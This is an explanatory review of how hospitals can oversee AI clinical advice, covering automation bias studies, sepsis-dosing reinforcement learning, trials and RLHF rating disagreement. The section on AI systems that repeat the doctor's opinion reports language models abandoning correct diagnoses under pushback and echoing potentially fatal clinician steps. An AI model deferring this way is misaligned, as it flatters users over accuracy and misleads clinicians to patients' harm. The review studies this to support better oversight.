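Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined ordinary consultations at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between July and September 2024. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently but aren't physicians. They could press a button to send their notes to GPT-4o, which replied with possible diagnoses, tests and treatments.

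Physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and found harmful recommendations in 115, or 7.8%. They considered 37 of these a major concern and 78 a minor one. In 67 of the 115 cases (58%), the harmful advice appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes. When the researchers followed up, they found no resulting harm to patients.

GPT-4o also gave useful warnings about risks in the clinicians' original notes, but by the researchers' count, clinicians acted on only 22% of the helpful advice. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than helpful advice.

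A less alarming explanation for much of the gap could be that clinicians were generally reluctant to change their plans. They made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of consultations. When the researchers reviewed the cases in the major category, they found that many were matters of judgement. Most involved omissions, such as GPT-4o endorsing a mistaken test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "adopt" that advice by doing nothing, but had to change the plan to adopt a useful warning.

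Physicians may show the same reluctance with newer systems, since those in the NOHARM trial often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. An overseer who worries only about people accepting too much advice may overlook the benefit they lose by ignoring good advice.

### Mistakes doctors would have made anyway

To find out how many mistakes an AI causes, researchers need to know how often doctors make the same mistakes without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a randomised trial that included this comparison. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, all difficult cases, while an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors saw its suggestions in 140 consultations. In the other 120, the system recorded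 the suggestions but did not show them to the doctors.

| When the AI's main suggestion was wrong | Consultations | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor saw the suggestion | 51 | 29 (57%) |
| Doctor did not see it | 47 | 19 (40%) |

The 57% can't be read as a measure of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, because doctors often reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own, as the second row shows. After adjustment, the rate was 17 percentage points higher when doctors saw the suggestion, but the difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 37, so the trial can't rule out either no effect or a large one.

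The assistant improved accuracy overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the share of consultations in which one was correct rose from 62% without the assistant to 75% with it, after adjustment. The gain came from the harder cases. In an exploratory analysis, doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant on the easiest quarter of cases. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors without it couldn't look anything up, as they normally could.

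The Kenyan study had no such comparison, so it can't show how many of the 67 harmful recommendations matched what clinicians would have done without AI. An overseer introducing a new system could collect this information by initially hiding its advice in a random sample of cases.

### AI systems that repeat the doctor's opinion

A doctor who is unsure may want to use the AI as a second opinion. This works poorly if the AI has already seen what the doctor thinks, as GPT-4o had in the Kenyan clinics.

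*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published cases. Each model first worked from the case alone, then received the case again with an expert clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, along with an instruction to do its own analysis. The share of answers that had at least three next steps in common with the clinician's rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

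The expert's list helped when it contained the correct diagnosis. The models then included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than they had alone, though they may have copied it. When the researchers supplied a clinician's list without the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o had the largest drop, at 29.8 points.

The misleading clinicians had also proposed harmful next steps. Over 20 attempts per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro, on its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

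Arguing with the AI may not settle the matter either. The researchers had a clinician argue for the correct diagnosis when a model was wrong and for a plausible but incorrect one when the model was right.

| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis | Gave up a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

A doctor learns almost nothing when GPT-4o switches to the doctor's view, because it switches whether or not the doctor is right. A switch by GPT-5 is stronger evidence that the doctor is right, but GPT-5 also usually keeps its diagnosis when it is wrong.

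Lopez and colleagues suggest asking the AI for its opinion before telling it the clinician's. Another remedy is to add a sentence saying that the clinician isn't confident. In the three models they tested, this greatly reduced the harmful steps that the models repeated most consistently, but GPT-5 still often repeated the most dangerous steps on some attempts.

They also tried keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of a model's 20 answers. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, averaged across the models, and kept 73.1% of the helpful steps. The rule would discard good advice that a model gives only occasionally. None of these models is now among the strongest, so an overseer should run the same test on the system the hospital uses.

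### Procedures for disagreement

These results support having the doctor and the AI each give an answer before seeing the other's. The overseer can then compare the two opinions and calculate how far the AI shifted the doctor's answer. Neither of the Imperial studies compared doctors who wrote down a dose first with doctors who didn't, so we don't know how much this protects against bad advice. Answering separately also takes time, so it may suit the first dose and major changes better than every hourly adjustment.

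*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses three rules that other writers have proposed for deciding whose answer a patient should get when a doctor and an AI disagree: defer to the AI, let the doctor overrule it, or ask another doctor. The paper tests the rules on an imaginary 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor would rather monitor the patient, who has had bleeding in the gut before and is worried about taking the drugs again. Guidelines don't settle which option is better.

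One argument for deferring to the AI is that it has probably learned from several experts, while the doctor is only one. This is less persuasive when those experts disagreed. The AI also may not have the information the patient gave the doctor. Pozzi and colleagues also point out that the doctor has to be able to explain the decision to the patient.

Letting the doctor always overrule the AI brings back the problem of false alarms. In the Imperial simulation, it would have discarded 29% of the safe advice.

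In sepsis, doctors' doses vary so much that the AI's dose will often differ from the treating doctor's, so asking another doctor about every disagreement would be impractical. It makes more sense to ask only about advice that the first doctor would stop. Suppose a second doctor independently reviews the 301 stopped recommendations from the earlier example, with the same error rates, and the hospital blocks only those that both doctors would stop.

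| | Unsafe advice blocked, out of 20 | Safe advice blocked, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor decides | 17 | 284 |
| Both doctors must agree | 14 | 82 |

With a second opinion, doctors accept about 200 more safe recommendations per 1,000, but also about three more unsafe ones. Two doctors with similar training would often make the same mistakes, so both increases would probably be smaller in practice. A hospital could still let the first doctor alone reject anything that breaks a hazard rule, and require a second opinion for the rest.

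Pozzi and colleagues argue that no single rule fits every disagreement, and that the doctor and the AI may both be wrong or both be partly right. They recommend first identifying the kind of disagreement. In the blood clot case, the patient's fear of bleeding matters a lot, so the doctor should discuss both options with the patient before anyone considers whether the doctor or the AI has better judgment. If the AI had lacked the history of bleeding, the doctor would need to add it and ask again.

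Explanations can help reviewers tell unsafe advice from unusual advice if they list facts a doctor can check. A doctor may be unable to judge why an AI recommends 0.30 rather than 0.20, but can easily see that it has used the wrong weight or missed a kidney problem.

It may also help to require anyone who stops a recommendation to name the harm they expect. Asked only "Would you stop this?", doctors may reject a dose because they prefer their own, even though Festor and colleagues explained the difference to them beforehand. None of these studies tested this requirement, but it would at least show which of the 284 false alarms came from a specific worry.

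### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Doctors also have to think about what happens if the patient is harmed. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated an American experiment about a cancer patient harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected the chemotherapy dose an AI recommended. In the original study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 adults to act as jurors. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams or a nonstandard dose of 4,500, and participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

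| Participants | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The later paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, but its other figures show where the decimal point belongs.)

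Only the first group rated accepting nonstandard advice significantly higher than rejecting it, and the difference was small. All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice, because that doctor went against both usual care and the AI's advice.

This could discourage doctors from rejecting advice that is usual but unsafe. If an AI had recommended a starch solution in 2005, a doctor who refused to give it would have gone against both the AI and common practice, even though later trials supported the refusal.

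Real jurors would also hear from expert witnesses on both sides, and an English court would ask whether a responsible body of doctors supported the decision. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The review recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, giving a reason beyond the fact that the AI produced it.

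Hospitals may ask doctors for reasons only when they reject an AI tool's advice. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool marks it as probable cancer. To overrule the tool, the specialist has to document and justify not taking a tissue sample, and risks being sued if the tool is right. Accepting the result may lead to an unnecessary procedure. If an overseer requires a written reason for both choices, doctors have less incentive to accept advice just to save time.

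### What US and EU law require

American law encourages developers to make human review possible. Under a 2016 law, software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One condition, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that doctors must be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

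The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, exempt software may now give a single recommendation, whereas the 2022 version required more than one. The FDA still treats software as a medical device if, for example, its advice calls for a response within 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't made clear which decisions count as time-critical, but a system that recommends sepsis doses every hour would almost certainly need regulation.

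The exemption depends on what the software lets a doctor review, but doctors might not review it. In the Imperial simulation, doctors did not clearly give the explanations more attention when the advice was dangerous.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, as Out-Law's *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* explains. Pozzi and colleagues cite the Act as one of several sources calling for people to be able to overrule an AI. But the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for many systems. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The compliance company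 Secure Privacy includes medical devices in this group in its guide *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*.

The legal scholar Nicholson Price thinks regulators rely too much on individual doctors, who often lack the time and expertise to check an AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he wants hospitals to give doctors limited, clearly defined checking duties for now. Eventually, he wants regulators to test how AI systems perform with minimal oversight from doctors, and experts to audit random samples of the systems' advice once the systems are approved.

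The Imperial figures support testing the AI separately from its reviewers. If 20 recommendations in 1,000 are unsafe and doctors stop 83% of them, three or four still get through. A hospital that knows only how many get through can't tell whether a low rate of harm comes from a safe system or from vigilant doctors, who may be less vigilant on a busy night.

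## Testing unusual advice against outcomes

Reviewers can recognise a dose that their colleagues would also call dangerous, but they can't reliably recognise one that is better than any they would prescribe. Patient outcomes can reveal both kinds of dose, as well as harms that experts miss, as happened with starch solutions.

To learn from outcomes, an overseer needs patients who received the recommended treatment. Hospital records contain thousands of these patients if half of all doctors use the treatment, but may contain only a handful if one doctor in a hundred does. Those few probably had something unusual about them that led their doctors to choose it. Records are therefore least informative about the most unusual advice, which the overseer most needs to test.

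### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the AI Clinician from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018).

1. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and described the patient at each step with 48 facts, such as age, blood pressure and test results.
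2. A computer sorted these descriptions into 750 groups of similar ones, called states.
3. For each state, it counted what had happened after each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Patients might have moved to another state, gone home or died. The researchers left out any change of state that they had seen fewer than five times.
4. Survival earned 100 points and death cost 100. The computer searched for the dose in each state that led to the highest expected score, taking all the later steps into account.

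The researchers built 500 versions, chose the one with the best score on a cautious estimate, and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. They estimated its score at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. A score of 84.5 would mean that fewer than 10% of patients died, whereas 16.4% of these patients actually died in hospital.

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients would have been on a vasopressor 30% of the time under its recommendations, compared with 17% under their doctors' treatment. The death rate was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the AI's. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the system could improve outcomes but needed testing in clinical trials.

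### Weighting the patients who happened to match

The AI Clinician had never been used to treat patients, so its score came from off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared under a decision rule nobody followed. The researchers used importance weighting, which gives the most weight to patients whose doctors happened to choose the treatment the AI would have recommended.

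At each step, the computer divides the probability that the AI would choose the patient's actual treatment by the probability that doctors would choose it. It then multiplies the results together:

weight = (AI's probability / doctors' probability) at step 1 × the same ratio at step 2 × …

estimated score = sum of (weight × outcome) / sum of weights

Suppose the AI always chooses a high dose in some state, and doctors chose it for 5% of patients in that state. A patient who received it has a weight of 1 / 0.05, or 20, at that step, so they count as 20 patients. A patient who received anything else has a weight of zero.

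If a patient has a 5% chance of following the plan at each of three steps, the chance of following the whole plan is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. Out of 20,000 patients, about two or three would have followed it. If two did and both survived, the plan's estimated survival rate would be 100%.

| How often doctors chose the AI's action at each step | Patients out of 20,000 who followed the plan for 3 steps | For 13 steps |
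|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14,580 | 5,084 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 160 | Fewer than 0.001 |
| 5% | 2.5 | Fewer than 0.001 |

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports that the average stay for sepsis patients in the Boston records was thirteen steps. The table assumes that each choice is independent of the last. Doctors who agree with the AI once are probably more likely to agree again, so the true numbers would be somewhat higher.

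Patients who match the plan can also have very different weights. The *effective sample size* shows how many equally weighted patients would give an estimate of about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

If four patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 4. If their weights are 97, 1, 1 and 1, it is 100² / 9,412, or about 1.06, so the estimate depends almost entirely on what happened to one person.

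Gottesman and colleagues trained a similar system on the Boston records and set aside 3,855 patients to test it. On average, only 25 of them had followed the system's whole plan. These patients were not typical, as they stayed for an average of 3.7 steps. The figure of 25 includes every patient with a weight above zero, so the formula could give an even lower figure. Even a plan that copied the doctors' most common choice at every step matched only 167 patients.

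The AI Clinician's developers tried to reduce this problem by assuming that their system would choose its preferred action 99% of the time and something else 1% of the time. Every patient then keeps some weight, but usually very little. In the 5% example, suppose a patient's treatment differed from the plan at one step, where the patient received a dose that doctors chose half the time. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, that patient has less than a ten-thousandth of the weight of someone whose treatment matched the whole plan.

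### Why treating nobody scored well

In most of the 500 versions in the original study, a rule of giving no fluid or vasopressor to anyone scored higher than the doctors did, a strange result that Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and receive neither treatment, and 5% of them die. The other 400 are severely ill and all receive treatment, and 40% of them die. Overall, 190 patients (19%) die under the doctors' care. A rule of treating nobody matches the care of only the 600 mildly ill patients, so its estimated death rate is 5%. That estimate leaves out the severely ill patients, who are the ones the rule would endanger.

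*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), a later study of sepsis dosing, gives much the same explanation. Its researchers decided not to use off-policy evaluation.

More matching patients wouldn't solve *confounding*, which arises when something affects both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Doctors may give less fluid to a patient who looks well in a way nobody recorded. If the AI also recommends less fluid, that patient's recovery will count in the AI's favour. The effective sample size doesn't measure this bias.

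Confounding also weakens the finding that patients did best when their doses were close to the AI's. Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against the gap between actual and recommended doses, and found the same pattern whether the recommendations came from their trained system, were random or were always for no treatment. Most of the recommended doses were small, so the patients with the largest gaps were usually those who had received very large doses because they were very ill.

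Their systems also gave some odd advice, tending to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the records contained many examples of that treatment failing but almost no evidence of what happens without it.

The advice also depended on chance during training. When the researchers sorted the patients into states again from a different random starting point, the new system agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices. Asking one finished system the same question repeatedly would not reveal this disagreement.

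### The developers' reply

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that their work was a proof of concept and that they had never claimed it was ready for patients.

Jeter's team showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their rebuilt version of the AI Clinician recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that the rebuilt version used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressors. They also found the example suspicious because the patient's own doctors had tolerated the low pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. The objection is fair, because one patient under another model can't show what the AI Clinician would have done, and the doctors may have had a reason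 that isn't in the data.

They agreed that the method uses only healthier patients when it scores a rule of treating nobody. But they argued that this couldn't explain the AI Clinician's score, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. That rules out the simplest version of the problem, but the patients whose treatment happened to match the AI's recommendations could still have been unusual in some other way.

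The developers also said they had kept the system close to ordinary practice. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. But the worked example also used 5%, and almost nobody followed that plan for three steps. Even if every choice in a plan is fairly common, hardly any patient may have received the whole plan.

Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, had co-written the paper with Gottesman, so the two sides agreed on much. The paper advises researchers to consider only actions that doctors have taken often enough to evaluate, and to prefer plans similar to what doctors already do. It also suggests letting a system offer several acceptable options, which would increase the number of patients whose treatment matched its advice and leave the final choice to the doctor.

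This caution prevents the system from discovering a treatment nobody has tried. Gottesman and colleagues accept this, and think a more realistic aim is to help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". When a developer reports that an AI's plan beats doctors in past records, an overseer should ask how many patients followed the plan. If 25 did, the result is a reason to investigate the plan further but is too weak to justify using it.

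### OVISS: vasopressin for 87% of patients

A system that makes one yes-or-no decision is easier to test than one that chooses among 25 combinations. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, trained in the OVISS study on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. Every hour, the system decided whether to start vasopressin in a patient already receiving noradrenaline. It earned points for survival and for short-term improvements, such as a lower noradrenaline dose.

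The researchers then applied the system to 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Doctors had given vasopressin to 31% of them, and the system would have given it to 87%. It would also usually have started the drug earlier.

With importance weighting, the system scored 31 points higher than the doctors (plausible range 15 to 52). The researchers also compared patients hour by hour, adjusting for recorded differences such as severity of illness. When care matched the system's advice, the odds of death were 0.81 times as high as when it didn't (range 0.73 to 0.91).

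This is stronger evidence than the AI Clinician had, but unrecorded differences could still explain it. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could account for the result if it were associated with about a 1.46-fold difference in both the chance that the advice was followed and the risk of death. Their data didn't include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control. They also suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, which could itself save lives.

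They tried to detect such bias by checking whether following the advice was related to dying in an odd-numbered or even-numbered hour. They found no relation, but the check could easily miss the kind of bias that matters most, because severely ill patients are no more likely to die in odd-numbered hours than in even-numbered ones. In a second, more useful check, following an arbitrary rule to start vasopressin two hours after shock began showed no clear link with survival.

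The main result was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. *ABC'S of AI* criticises the reward itself. A death subtracted 20 points and each reduction in noradrenaline added one, so small gains over many hours could outweigh a death.

According to the same guide, the simple rules in the comparison were too easy to beat. One started vasopressin only when noradrenaline passed 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A threshold of 0.25 would have been a fairer test, and if it did as well as the AI, a hospital could use the simple rule instead. Critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah, quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, says OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

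A smaller study shows how easily records can support a different rule. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once the noradrenaline dose reached 0.25. About 31% of patients died when doctors followed the protocol, compared with 53% when they didn't. The difference remained after adjustment for severity.

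Patients did better when their care matched the OVISS system, and also when it matched a protocol that withheld vasopressin from many patients the system would have treated. Both rules might be better than what doctors do without one. Another possible explanation is that patients whose illness follows a typical course are more likely both to receive care that matches a rule and to survive.

In de Nadal's study, nine of the 19 patients who received vasopressin before the threshold developed an irregular heartbeat, compared with five of the 38 whose doctors withheld it after the threshold. The groups were small and the patients very different, so the comparison is only a reason to watch for this side effect.

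### When chance decides which doctor a patient sees

Disagreement among doctors can provide a fairer test. Suppose a hospital assigns sepsis patients to intensive care doctors by rota, and some of those doctors start vasopressin much earlier than others. The early starters' patients should be about as ill as the other doctors' patients, even in ways nobody recorded. If they survive more often, it is probably because of something their doctors did.

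Suppose the early starters give vasopressin early to 60% of their patients, and 36% of their patients die. The late starters give it early to 20%, and 37% die. The effect of early treatment on patients whose treatment depended on which doctor they saw is:

(36% − 37%) / (60% − 20%) = −2.5 percentage points

So early vasopressin would save about one in 40 of these patients. The calculation doesn't apply to patients whom every doctor would treat the same way, or to a dose that no doctor gives.

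Chan, Gentzkow and Yu's study of pneumonia diagnosis relied on this kind of chance assignment, and it also shows how the method can go wrong. The calculation above depends on three assumptions:

- Chance really does decide who sees which doctor. This fails if the hospital sends its most difficult patients to particular doctors. An overseer can check whether the groups have similar ages and test results on arrival.
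- The doctors' other habits don't affect the result. If early starters also give antibiotics sooner, vasopressin may get the credit.
- The early starters treat everyone the late starters would have treated early, and some others as well.

The third assumption did not hold for the radiologists, because they seem to have differed in skill as well as caution. Simply comparing cautious radiologists with relaxed ones would therefore have mixed the effect of extra diagnoses with the effect of being worse at reading X-rays.

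The method also needs many patients. An overseer would need about 36,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between death rates of 36% and 37%.

### Expert disagreement as a reason to randomise

A randomised trial deliberately assigns patients to treatments by chance. Doctors may feel uneasy about this because most of them have a view about which treatment is better. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that a trial is ethical if the expert community genuinely disagrees about which treatment is better, a condition he called *clinical equipoise*. Under this standard, a doctor who firmly prefers one treatment can still enrol patients, knowing that equally competent colleagues prefer the other.

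Expert disagreement makes AI advice hard to judge, but it can also justify a trial. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, cite wide variation in practice as part of the background to VASSPR, a trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternated monthly between two strategies. One recommended starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, and the other recommended waiting until it reached 0.4. The trial randomly assigned each hospital's first strategy, and doctors could depart from the current strategy for an individual patient.

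Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) appears to report on the same trial. Among 3,959 patients at 13 American hospitals, starting vasopressin early improved neither survival nor recovery.

This counts against the idea that starting vasopressin earlier in most patients would save many lives. It doesn't refute OVISS, whose system was also based on how long the patient had been in shock and how badly the organs were failing. A system that picks the right patients could help even if a fixed threshold doesn't. But the OVISS system would have given the drug to 87% of patients, so it wasn't very selective.

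Another trial tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. In ARISE FLUIDS, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,000 patients with early septic shock to either less fluid and earlier vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors. Both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital, though the true difference could plausibly be up to 2.7 days in either direction. Fluid in the lungs occurred in 0.6% of patients assigned to less fluid and 5.0% of those assigned to more.

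Neither trial used an AI's recommendations. According to *ABC'S of AI*, most AI tools in critical care have not had a prospective test, in which doctors use the tool on new patients. The Pittsburgh trial of live alerts is prospective, but it mainly measures whether doctors act on the alerts.

Researchers can test AI advice by showing it to a random half of doctors and comparing the two groups' patient outcomes, but this is inefficient if the doctors and the AI usually agree. If the advice changes treatment for one patient in five, its effect on the overall death rate is only a fifth as large as its effect among those patients, so the trial needs about 25 times as many people as a trial of those patients alone.

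A more efficient trial would have the doctor and the AI each record a recommendation and randomise only the patients for whom they differ. It would need to examine five times as many patients as it enrolled, which is much easier than enrolling 25 times as many. A panel would also need to accept both options as reasonable before a patient was randomised.

That last condition is hardest to meet for the most unusual advice. If every expert rejects a dose, there is no disagreement to justify a trial. Peltan and colleagues deliberately chose two thresholds within the range of current practice. An overseer could first test advice near the edge of that range. If patients did well, some experts might then support going further, which could make a second trial ethical. But this could take years, and these gradual steps could never test a treatment that works only if doctors adopt all of it at once.

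### What a trial leaves open

Trials are poor at detecting rare harms. If a side effect doesn't occur in any of *n* patients, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. ARISE FLUIDS analysed 481 patients in its early vasopressor group, so a harm that none of them suffered could still affect about one patient in 160. At that rate, a system that recommended early vasopressors for 100,000 patients could harm about 600 of them.

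A trial also measures an average effect, which may not apply to the next patient. A treatment that saves some people and kills as many others would show no overall effect. Researchers can compare groups, such as older and younger patients, but the groups soon become too small to give reliable answers. Individual recommendations therefore still need checking, even after a good trial result.

By the time a trial ends, the hospital may also be using a different AI model. ARISE FLUIDS enrolled its first patient in October 2021 and published its results in June 2026. VASSPR began in February 2024, and the Italian report appeared in October 2026. A developer could replace a model several times in either period, and a new version may give different advice for the same patient.

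A hospital can keep using the version that the trial tested, but it will miss later improvements. It could also test a treatment strategy that doesn't depend on the software, such as starting vasopressin at a particular dose of noradrenaline, so that the result still applies after an update. If the strategy is too complicated to write down without the AI, the overseer can run the old and new versions on the same past cases and have doctors review every important difference, because the trial is evidence for the new version only where both versions give the same advice.

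## Training models on conflicting expert judgements

Trial results arrive slowly and cover few decisions, so developers also train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' answers. When experts disagree about an answer, the developer has to decide what the system should learn from their judgements. That choice affects which unusual advice reaches an overseer.

### From ratings to advice

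The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes three stages:

1. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one.
2. A reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula:

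probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split. But the scores will be equal whether raters see little difference between the answers or half of them think A is dangerous and the other half think B is.

In practice, reward models often fail to predict when raters will disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of chatbot answers in which several people had judged each pair. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other, mostly over style or ambiguous questions. Standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on these pairs as on pairs that raters agreed about. Training on every rater's vote instead of only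 the majority's didn't solve the problem. A language model trained on such scores will tend to learn one side's answer.

### Random error, shared error and conflicting values

Adding raters helps if their mistakes are independent. Suppose three raters each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. All three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in another 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

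If the judges all make the same mistakes, the majority's accuracy stays at 70%. Real experts' mistakes probably overlap only in part. The middle row of the table assumes that all the judges are wrong on the same 20% of cases and make independent mistakes on the rest.

| Judges' mistakes | Two judges agree | Majority of three is right | Majority of nine is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 78.4% | 90.1% |
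| Partly shared | 82.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% |
| Identical | 100% | 70% | 70% |

The judges agree most in the bottom row, where adding more judges helps least. A developer who looked only at agreement would therefore trust that row most. A reward model trained on doctors' opinions in 2005 would probably have favoured starch solutions, no matter how many doctors had rated them.

Conflicting values are a different problem, because neither side has to be wrong. If half of a panel would give a patient with a small clot a full dose of blood thinners and the other half would give none, averaging their answers produces a half dose, which nobody recommended.

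Physicians sometimes split over cases that set one value against another. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians each chose between two options in such cases. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the votes.

Pooling the votes can also hide how much an answer matters to a minority. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative.

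One paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. As an illustration, suppose that when the chatbot mentions the grants, 20% of users gain 10 points each and the other 80% lose one point each. The average user gains 1.2 points, but four in five raters vote against the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Similarly, a medical chatbot could learn to drop a warning that is vital for people with kidney disease and slightly annoying for everyone else.

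Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Raters may also have a reason to lie, since a doctor who favours one treatment could help it by ranking its strongest rival last. An overseer who cares about rare but serious harms should therefore ask developers to collect ratings of how harmful each answer is, as NOHARM did, in addition to raters' preferences.

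### Keeping the dissenting ratings

The simplest alternative to a majority vote is to train on every rating. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies, then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings.

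| Ratings used in training | Change in the models' toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Training only on replies where raters agreed completely may have done worse partly because it left less data, since they agreed on only about 15% of replies. Averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping them all, so the experiment is stronger evidence against discarding disagreement than against averaging it. It also couldn't show whether averaging produces bad compromises, because every version was trained to reduce toxicity.

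Another approach is to let raters accept more than one answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge replies to questions on which cultural background might matter. Three people judged each set of three replies. For 79% of the 107 questions, at least two of the three people accepted more than one reply, and picking only one would have discarded the others.

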